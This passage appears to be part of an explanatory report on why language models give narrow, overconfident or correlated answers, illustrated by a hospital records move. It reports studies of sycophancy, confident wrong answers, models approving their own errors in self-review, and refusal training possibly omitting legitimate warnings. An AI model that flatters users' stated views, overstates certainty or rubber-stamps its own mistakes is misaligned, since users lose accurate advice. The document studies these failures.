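In another example, from the census, 66% of the students named their own country when asked to name one, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. Skobelev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but didn't meaningfully change the variety of replies to general instructions.

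They then trained the four models on people's answers. With enough answers, the ratios moved towards 1 from both above and below. A theorem in the paper explains why. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, their matching probabilities differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). A model that reproduces people's probabilities closely enough must therefore give answers about as varied as theirs, so training on examples doesn't have to cause collapse.

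This remedy needs a large collection of the answers the developer wants, and none exists for the risks of moving one hospital's records. A model can also match people's variety without matching their answers. If 70% of experts recommend the first of two options and a model recommends the second 70% of the time, two randomly chosen experts will agree 58% of the time, and so will two of the model's answers. The ratio is then a perfect 1, even though the model usually gives the minority's advice.

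### Tasks with a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming can reduce the range of methods a model uses for another reason. The grading program gives every correct answer the same reward, so a model that always uses one correct method scores as highly as a model that alternates between two. Training can therefore eliminate the second method without lowering the average reward.

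The more common method also tends to gain probability faster. In the simplest version of this training, each update changes an answer's internal score in proportion to the answer's current probability. Suppose two correct methods have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the model is wrong the rest of the time. The first update raises the common method's score 2.5 times as much as the other's. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that a rare correct answer gets a larger reward than a common one.

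Karouzos and colleagues found that this stage had little effect on average. It restored 4 percentage points of the base model's variety in the reasoning version of Olmo 3 and removed 5 in the direct version. On school mathematics problems, however, it removed 37 points from the direct version. Models that went straight from the base stage to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Those trained on programming kept 88%, compared with 99% for those trained to follow instructions about format. However, the models that went straight to reinforcement learning solved only 50% to 61% of the school problems, compared with 93% for the full reasoning version.

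This training also encourages a model to reason before it answers, which could affect its replies to the manager's questions. Parikh tested 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. But when Karouzos and colleagues made Olmo 3 skip its reasoning, its answers became no more varied overall, and on many tasks they became less accurate. Both results can be true, because Parikh measured how common a model's answers were among all models, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's answers varied. Neither result suggests that the manager should switch reasoning off before making an important decision.

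### What refusal training might leave out

A model's preference stack consists of preference tuning, written principles for its behavior, and refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Refusal training could remove useful options along with dangerous ones. Suppose the manager asks how a thief might take advantage of the weekend when both systems are open. If the model refuses, she knows she has no answer and can go to the hospital's security staff. It would be worse if the model gave her a list that looked complete but left out theft by temporary workers.

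The earlier formula shows how this could happen. Raters or written rules assign a very low reward to detailed instructions for a crime. A reward model may then also give a low score to a harmless warning that uses similar words. When β is small, a score a few tenths lower is enough to make the warning rare.

The comparisons between training stages do not test this hypothesis about the mechanism. Developers usually mix refusal examples with ordinary ones, so a drop in variety after a whole stage could come from either kind. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety training left models with harmless stories about lighthouse keepers, but their suggestion has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they asked models for several answers with a probability for each, the replies became more varied without becoming less safe, so at least some of the missing variety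 must have been harmless.

To test this directly, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with refusal examples and one without, and ask both to list the security risks of the hospital's move. Specialists who didn't know which copy wrote which list could then count the legitimate warnings that only the copy trained without refusal examples gave.

### When a narrower range is better

When a question has one right answer, variety in a model's answers mostly comes from mistakes. The base version of Olmo 3 already found the right answer to nearly every school mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, so later training mainly made it do so more reliably.

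Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers only, to estimate how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the loss remained, so almost all of it came from removing mistakes. On another set, 38% remained. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with strict formatting rules, so a substantial part of the narrowing on these two kinds of task was a loss of variety among correct answers.

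Narrowing can also improve answers when many are acceptable. The tuned versions' stories were much more alike, but they won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. The judge was another language model, which may have the same bias toward conventional stories, although base models do often write badly. A reader who wants only one story needs it to be good and has little use for variety.

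Removing harmful suggestions is an even clearer gain. If one in twenty base-model replies advises deleting the old records on Friday to save time, the manager loses nothing when tuning removes that advice.

A list of risks is harder to improve in this way. Raters can reward a list for mentioning a risk, such as records being attached to the wrong patient, only if the risk appears in at least one of the lists they see. If the model leaves it out of both, raters choose for other reasons, such as which list is clearer or sounds more confident, and tuning on that choice doesn't bring the missing risk back.

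## How do style and the wording of the question add to the problem?

Preference tuning helps give each model a house style, meaning the usual format, tone and length of its answers. This style can limit how many risks fit into a reply and make a wrong reply more convincing. The hospital manager's question can add another error if its wording is misleading, because every model she asks receives the same words.

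### What fits into five bullet points

A model that habitually answers with five bullet points of two lines each will leave at least five of the auditor's ten risks out of every list, even if it could produce all ten. Giving each risk the same space also obscures how much they differ in severity. Staff training and mismatched patient records each get two lines, although a training problem may mean an afternoon of overtime, while mismatched records may kill a patient.

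Experiments on format are relevant to this case but don't test it directly. *The Price of Format* sent five small models the same requests both as plain text and inside the template that chat products use to mark who is speaking. The plain-text requests gave more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama 3's endings was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. Just putting the words "user" and "assistant" around the request also reduced variety. The manager can't remove the template from a chat product, but she can choose the format of the answer.

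In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated 31 of the one-word census questions and asked for the answers in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. When the models were simply asked to pick a word, the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the format mostly strengthened the models' existing preferences. But it also changed some answers completely. For example, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean when asked for a colour in ordinary chat, but always chose it in JSON.

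Not every format narrows the answers. Only six of the 44 models changed by more than chance could easily explain. Two other data formats had no clear overall effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the replies slightly more varied. None of these experiments varied the length of a list of risks, so the effect of asking for five bullet points is an inference. The manager can still ask for as many risks as the model can produce, with a likelihood and a severity for each, though she will probably get more weak entries too.

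### Confident wording and the reader

Models often sound confident when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40% of the time. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but the absence of one is not much reassurance. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that also applies to hospitals, a model may tell the manager less about uncertainty when a decision is serious and she most needs to know about it.

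In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Links made them less likely to rely on wrong answers. So did explanations that contradicted themselves, although only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

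Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models they used are now old, but the result is at least as much about readers as about models. When they matched the hedging to the model's internal probability of being right, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

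Plain wording can persuade people more than emphatic wording. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale before and after reading an AI's message. Hedged messages moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2, and plainly worded ones, the model's default, 15.6. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so the experiment measured influence, not how often people accept errors. People who already held a strong belief moved less, which suggests that the manager is most open to influence on the parts of the plan she knows least about.

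In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for wrong answers to questions that people had answered with 95% confidence on average. The assistants persuaded people 29% of the time and shifted their confidence by 29 percentage points. When people had received feedback on the assistant's earlier answers, an assistant with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one with an unhelpful record. Without feedback, the record made no difference. The manager seldom finds out which of a model's earlier suggestions were right, so her situation is closer to that of the people without feedback.

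Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on a board. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. When the message described the piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves but still 74% of the right ones. But the researchers added those hedges knowing which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

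The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not change how confident people were in their decisions. The AI's stated certainty did, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (a partial eta squared of 0.12, or 12% of the variation not explained by the other factors). All these experiments used facts, opinions, puzzles or similar short tasks, so applying their results to a manager planning a real move is an inference.

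### When the question suggests the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view the user appears to hold. Preference tuning can encourage it if raters give higher scores to replies that agree with them.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for this effect inside the network. They found a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between words, which carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, where it influences which answer the model retrieves. Switching off these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. The user's opinion therefore affects the answer itself, not only how politely the model words it.

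Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured the effect on decisions by asking 106 models from more than twenty companies about 20 personal choices, allowing only yes or no as an answer. Half the choices were matters of taste, such as a cat's name, and half were more consequential, such as whether to rent or buy a home. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement. Across all the choices, such statements raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with an increase in 105 of the 106 models.

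In Olmo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a preference rose from 19 points to 42 during preference tuning. It also rose during the later training of the three other open models Parikh examined, so tuning appears to be one cause.

Smaller changes in wording mattered too. The table shows how often the models said yes, averaged over both options in each choice.

| Wording | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
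|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The 71% means that models often approved both options. If a model approves one option with probability a and the other with probability b, it approves both in separate chats with probability ab, which is at least a + b − 1. Since a + b averages 1.42, models would approve both options in at least 42% of such pairs of chats. A manager who asked in one chat whether to move everything in a weekend, and in another whether to move one department at a time, could easily get two approvals.

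Newer models tended to agree less when "right?" was added to a neutral question about which choice was better. Claude Fable 5 said yes 32 points less often with that ending, but 14 points more often with "maybe?". The models that resisted "right?" still tended to agree when the user stated a preference. Parikh concludes that these models respond to a particular phrasing and do not consistently discount leading questions.

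Both options in this experiment were defensible, so agreement was not necessarily a mistake. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, where agreement with a wrong answer is clearly an error. When the user wrote "we think" before a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points to 28%. Larger models adopted wrong answers less often, but every model was less accurate when the user suggested one. Saying that the reply was for a very important project made almost no difference, so the manager probably can't fix this by adding that patients' lives are at stake.

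Tone can have a much larger effect than stakes. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 93% of the time on one group of topics when the user wrote casually, as if to a friend, but only 5% of the time with neutral wording and 2% with expert wording. The researchers had already found sycophancy on these topics, so the 93% does not apply to conversation in general.

### "Help me make this move work"

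A manager who types "help me make this move work" has already decided to go ahead. A useful reply would cover what could go wrong, such as a broken laboratory link, staff who have not practised the new routines or the lack of a senior doctor in charge. If she asks "should we make this move?", reasons against the plan also become relevant, such as the long dip in efficiency, the lack of a way back on Sunday or the option of moving one department at a time. Even a model that isn't sycophantic might leave these out when answering the first request, because she didn't ask whether to go ahead.

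Changing the wording of a question can reveal more than asking it repeatedly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of replies to "should we make this move?" mention that the move can't be reversed, but only 10% of replies to "help me make this move work" do. The chance that at least one of five replies to the second question mentions it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), which is still lower than the chance for a single reply to the first. Parikh's results on yes-or-no choices are the closest measurement for decisions, but they don't show which risks each question would bring out in a plan.

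A question can also mislead by leaving something out. The manager may not say that the hospital will keep admitting patients, and a model may then plan for a building that is empty all weekend. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked a necessary detail. Models attempted 471 answers, but they first stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27. Of the answers that relied on a guess, 52% were wrong. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. Five replies to the manager could therefore all rest on the same unstated assumption.

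### A second model with the same question

Asking a different company's model does not remove an error that the question introduces. Suppose two models share no training. Each fails to mention that there is no way back 90% of the time when the manager asks for help with the move, and 40% of the time when she asks whether to make it. For either wording, the models miss this risk independently of each other. If half of all managers use each wording, each model misses the risk 65% of the time overall, and both miss it 48.5% of the time, rather than the 42% expected if their errors were independent overall. The resulting error correlation of about 0.27 comes entirely from the question. The arithmetic is the same as for Eckhardt and Lee's two coins, with the manager's wording as the shared condition.

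Measurements suggest that a user's stated view influences models' answers. Stating a preference moved 105 of Parikh's 106 models in the same direction, and all 14 models Seo and colleagues tested were less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. A suggestion can also lead different models to the same wrong answer. If the manager writes "we think the transfer will take 24 hours", two models that would otherwise have given different wrong estimates may both answer 24.

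Seo and colleagues found that models followed a wrong answer less often when the user attributed it to ChatGPT than to most other outside sources. The manager might therefore get a more independent review by presenting the plan as another system's draft, although nobody has shown that this works for plans. It would not help the model notice a fact she left out of the brief, which a human reviewer who read only that brief could also miss.

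## Can the same model reveal its own mistakes?

Suppose the hospital manager asks a neutral question and leaves nothing out of her brief. She can then check the answer with the same model by asking again in several new chats to see whether the replies agree, or by pasting the answer back in and asking what is wrong with it. Asking again can only expose errors that vary between replies. A review could in principle also expose an error that appears in every reply, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

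### When repeated answers agree

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement among repeated replies predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They collected 50 replies to each question, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For each set of 50 replies, Ding calculated the share that gave the most common answer and checked whether that answer was right.

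Agreement among the replies was a weak sign of correctness. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness, which is 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and subject. It was lowest for the full-size GPT-4.1 on the science questions. In 77% of that model's sets of replies to those questions, at least 80% of the replies agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets.

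The table compares the models on the science questions. The last column is a calculation from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Wrong when agreement was that high | Wrong when agreement was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
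| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all its sets of replies. Learning that the replies in a set agreed would lower the estimated chance of an error only to 48%. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same information would lower it from 42% to 28%. The full-size model was no more accurate than mini on these questions, but it repeated its answers more often.

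The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore reran part of the experiment with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 replies to each. GPT-4.1's replies again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82% on average), although each model was right on 48% of the questions. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement was also a poorer guide to correctness for GPT-4.1. A few of the science questions also seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong official answer, so some answers counted as confident errors may not be wrong.

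GPT-4.1 is an old model and, unlike most current models, wasn't trained to reason. In a small additional test, Ding collected ten replies to each of 48 science questions from newer Claude models, which reason before answering. For Claude Opus 4.7, at least 80% of the replies gave the same answer on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of such answers were wrong. The exact figures mean little with so few questions, but they give no reason to think that reasoning has solved the problem.

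### Why a consistent model can be the worst case

Agreement measures how strongly a model prefers an answer, whether or not the answer is right. If the model says 24 hours in 95% of its replies about the 40-hour transfer, collecting five hundred replies instead of fifty will still show about 95% agreement. When training has made the model strongly prefer a wrong answer, its replies won't vary enough to warn of the mistake.

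In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to test how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a preference explains. For each set of replies, they used other sets on the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer, then simulated independent replies with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in the science questions and 59% to 78% in the mathematics questions. For five open-weight models that they tested themselves, the simulation reproduced almost all of this agreement.

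A stable preference for one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement, and collecting more replies only measures that preference more precisely. The analysis does not show where the preference comes from. It also does not establish why the simulation worked less well for GPT-4.1 than for the open-weight models, because the researchers collected the open-weight models' replies in a different way.

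Models sometimes favor an option for its position in the list rather than its content. When Ding reordered the four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. If the manager asks a model to choose between two plans, the votes may partly reflect which plan came first unless she swaps their order in half of the chats.

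Changing the prompt does not always help. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it, although each had written a different prompt. (An average of two or three people tried each question.)

A model can also be consistent between writing and reviewing. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a particular property, then asked it whether its output had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the new question.

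The models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to repeat more clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This was still true after the researchers accounted for the models' benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to establish a cause, and a model that reviews itself inconsistently is not much better, since its objections may be unrelated to how it wrote the plan. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own plan as evidence that the plan is safe.

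Disagreement is the more useful signal. In every row of the table, answers with lower agreement were wrong more than 60% of the time. Ding also calculated that stopping as soon as a consensus emerged would have required 60% fewer replies without raising the error rate.

### Is checking easier than answering?

A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, because a repeated digit is easy to spot. Reviewing a plan is less useful to the manager when its errors are harder to spot. For example, checking whether the supplier's software can merge duplicate patient numbers takes the same knowledge as writing that part of the plan.

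Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared the two kinds of task using 37 models and nine benchmarks. In their set-up, one model answers a question and a checker approves or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the first model tries again until the checker approves. Suppose that a share p of the answers are right, and that the checker approves a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. With enough attempts, the improvement in accuracy approaches

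gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right. A checker that approves every answer gives the correct verdict 70% of the time, but the approved answers are no more accurate than the original set. If the checker approves 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, about 73.5% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. If it approves only 40% of the wrong ones, the gain is almost 15 points. A review therefore helps little unless the checker rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones.

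In one study, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. Models that solved more problems correctly were more likely to approve their own wrong answers. The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A jury experiment covered in the next section also found that a model gains almost nothing from scoring its own candidate answers.

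Self-checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. Listing risks for a hospital depends mostly on knowledge, so it is probably among the tasks where self-checking helps least. All the models in this study were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do better.

Earlier research on self-correction reached similar conclusions. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models' reasoning became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed such studies the same year and concluded that the main difficulty is finding the error. Tyen and colleagues found that models could often correct a faulty chain of reasoning once told where the error was. This gap between correcting an error and finding it resembles the one Chen and colleagues found between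 judging an item and listing it.

Evidence from newer and stronger models is more encouraging. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad problems. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and each model then marked its own steps. On most problems, all three got more verdicts right than they would have by calling every step correct, which means they flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

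The three models varied a lot in how well they found their own errors. GPT-5 did so more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything correct. Weaker models in the wider test also approved nearly every step.

Pandit and colleagues also compared two uses of extra computing time: one longer check or many short ones. Letting a small open model, gpt-oss-20B, reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 on a scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones. A majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the same model barely changed the score. One careful review is therefore probably more useful to the manager than several hurried ones, although a step in a proof is easier to judge than a step in a hospital's plan.

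### Does a model go easier on its own mistakes?

Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it more highly than other text. This self-preference would make self-review unreliable, but a model's approval of most of its own mistakes doesn't prove self-preference. The model may approve most mistakes, whoever made them, or its errors may be so convincing that any reviewer would miss them.

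In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates these explanations. They tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or where a finding is. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh chat, judged whether its answers were correct. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

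The researchers then collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge all of them, without saying who had written which. This gives three things to compare. If a checker is lenient in general, it will approve other models' errors often too. If a model's errors are unusually convincing, the other five checkers will also approve them often. Any approval beyond both of these is specific to a model judging its own errors. In simplified form, the statistical model was

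log-odds of approval = checker's leniency + persuasiveness of the writer's errors + own-error effect,

where the last term applies only if the checker is also the writer. Its exponential is the odds ratio, which is 1 if authorship makes no difference. For the six models, it ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker would otherwise approve half of a set of wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises that to 70%, and 8.53 raises it to 90%.

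In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. This is only weak evidence that it favours itself, because Gemini's errors were evidently hard to spot. GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own or Claude Sonnet 4's.

The own-error effect can occur without a preference for familiar writing. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the same questions again without seeing their first answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again when checking its answer, and so mark the wrong answer as correct.

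This also weakens the common advice to have the model solve the problem again from scratch and compare the results. When the researchers checked answers this way, between 83% and 95% of the wrong ones passed, depending on the dataset. Fewer passed when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

The models' average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of answering, reviewing and revising. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the reviewer's approval, while at most 6% ended up corrected.

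These models have only about four to eight billion parameters, and medical images seem particularly difficult for them. In a separate comparison, they approved wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about ordinary images. The 71% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a leading model reviewing a written plan. The own-error effect is more likely to apply there, because all six models showed it, but nobody has measured it for plans.

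### Does a fresh chat help?

One weakness of reviewing the plan in the original conversation is that the model's own arguments for it are still part of the input. Starting a fresh chat removes them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how much difference this makes and compared it with switching to another model.

The experiment used 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Song ran 90 review sessions under each of ten conditions, or 900 sessions in all. A program checked the problems reported in each review against the planted errors.

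To score a review, Song used F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall R, the share of planted errors found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives the averages for five of the ten conditions. In the last two rows, the reviewer received only the text, as in the fresh session with Opus 4.6.

| Reviewer | F1 | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched |
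|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 23.9% | 34.2% |

The fresh session scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than a review in the same conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It didn't find more of the planted errors, but it raised fewer points unrelated to them. A second review in the same conversation did significantly worse than a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but not significantly higher than the fresh session with Opus 4.6.

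A fresh chat also seems to find mostly the same errors as the original conversation. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found, divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 60% between a fresh session and the original conversation, 52% between two fresh sessions with Opus 4.6, and 46% between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

A second review found more additional errors when it came from a different model. One fresh review by Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second fresh Opus review brought the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead brought it to 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant. But the GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Opus reviews together.

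GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 texts that had no failed sessions. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment is decent evidence against using Opus 4.6 twice, but it doesn't show that mixing models is better than using the strongest reviewer twice.

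### How far to trust Song's experiment

The records behind the same-model results have serious problems. Song found that in one run of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the reported problems appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded the run because these may not have been real model output. Including it would lower the same-conversation score from 27.1% to 24.5% and make the fresh session look more useful. The remaining same-model records have no raw output to check them against. Song also excluded 14 failed sessions with the other models.

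The matching program is another weakness. It looks partly for shared Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed errors that Opus 4.6 had found. It could also credit a review for pointing to the right line without identifying the error. It counted reports of genuine problems that nobody had planted as false alarms. Song did not check the program's matches by hand.

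The results also varied a lot between runs. The three runs of fresh Opus reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Different combinations of runs gave 45% to 57% for a mixed pair and 30% to 43% for two Opus reviews, and both headline figures come from the top of these ranges. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. The model may therefore have read the list of planted errors, though its reviews contain no sign that it did.

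Song is the only author, and the three earlier preprints the experiment builds on have not been peer reviewed either. A public review of this paper's first version prompted some additions. Claude also wrote the texts, planted the errors, produced the same-model reviews, wrote analysis scripts and drafted much of the paper, so the study itself depends partly on a single model. For instance, the planted errors may be of kinds that Claude easily generates.

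Song applied the same comparison to published results from an older set of models and found no detectable difference between a mixed pair of reviews and two same-model reviews. That test used different tasks, and reviewers only had to judge whether each answer contained an error, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result. The main result's figures are best treated as provisional until someone repeats the experiment with complete records.

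### What self-review catches and what it misses

Song's results by error type are the closest evidence on which errors a model finds in its own documents. Each text contained one error of each type. The table shows how often a fresh session with Opus 4.6 found each type, and how often GPT-5.4 did when it was also given the original request.

| Type of planted error | Opus 4.6, fresh session | GPT-5.4 |
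|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Contradiction within the text | 37% | 53% |
| Recoverability gap | 19% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |
| Missing context | 13% | 26% |

Both models found wrong facts and contradictions much more often than the other types of error. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they fit Fox and colleagues' finding that their checkers caught additions and alterations in medical notes far more reliably than omissions. With a contradiction, the reviewer also has two sentences to compare.

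The same weakness appears in mathematics. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that dealt with only some of the possible cases. The human markers noticed the missing cases, but a fairly strong open model accepted the step. Everything the proof did include may have looked reasonable.

A review by the same model has a fair chance of catching a contradiction in the manager's plan, such as a transfer that starts at 18:00 on one page and 20:00 on another. It may also catch arithmetic slips, a wrong date or a task with two different owners. It is less likely to detect that the plan has no paper procedure for Saturday's patients, particularly if the model left that out of its first list of risks. And if the model works from the false assumption that the laboratory link reconnects automatically, it will probably approve that claim in the plan.

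Jin and colleagues improved self-review by making the question more specific. In their method, the model produces a rival answer and names a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. In a fresh chat, the model then checks the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and the original answer is accepted or rejected based on the result. The method approved 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method they tried. It also rejected about 38% of right answers, a figure calculated from their published averages. Over five rounds of revision, it kept accuracy from falling but did not meaningfully improve it.

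The manager could similarly ask "which step shows that each record still belongs to the right patient?" instead of "is this plan sound?" The model can answer that by searching the plan, and if there is no such step, she can see that it is missing. The plan doesn't contain enough information to settle the question about the laboratory link, so she would need to give the model the supplier's documentation or ask the supplier.

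## Do other models make the same mistakes, and when does asking them help?

If the hospital manager has no documentation to hand, she might show the plan to another company's model. A model trained on different text and different raters' judgments could correctly describe how the laboratory link works, or mention the patients who arrive on Saturday night. But models from different companies share more errors than one might expect, and when two are wrong about the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. Asking several models helps most on questions with many possible wrong answers. On other questions, a vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone.

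### How often do two models choose the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for every pair of models, how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The study used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. HELM, from Stanford, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

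When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have at random.

Some pairs were closely related, such as two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who paid for both would have gained little from the second model.

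When two models both erred, they were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often on their shared errors. According to the HELM regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same option on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. A user who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

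### Measuring similarity between accurate models

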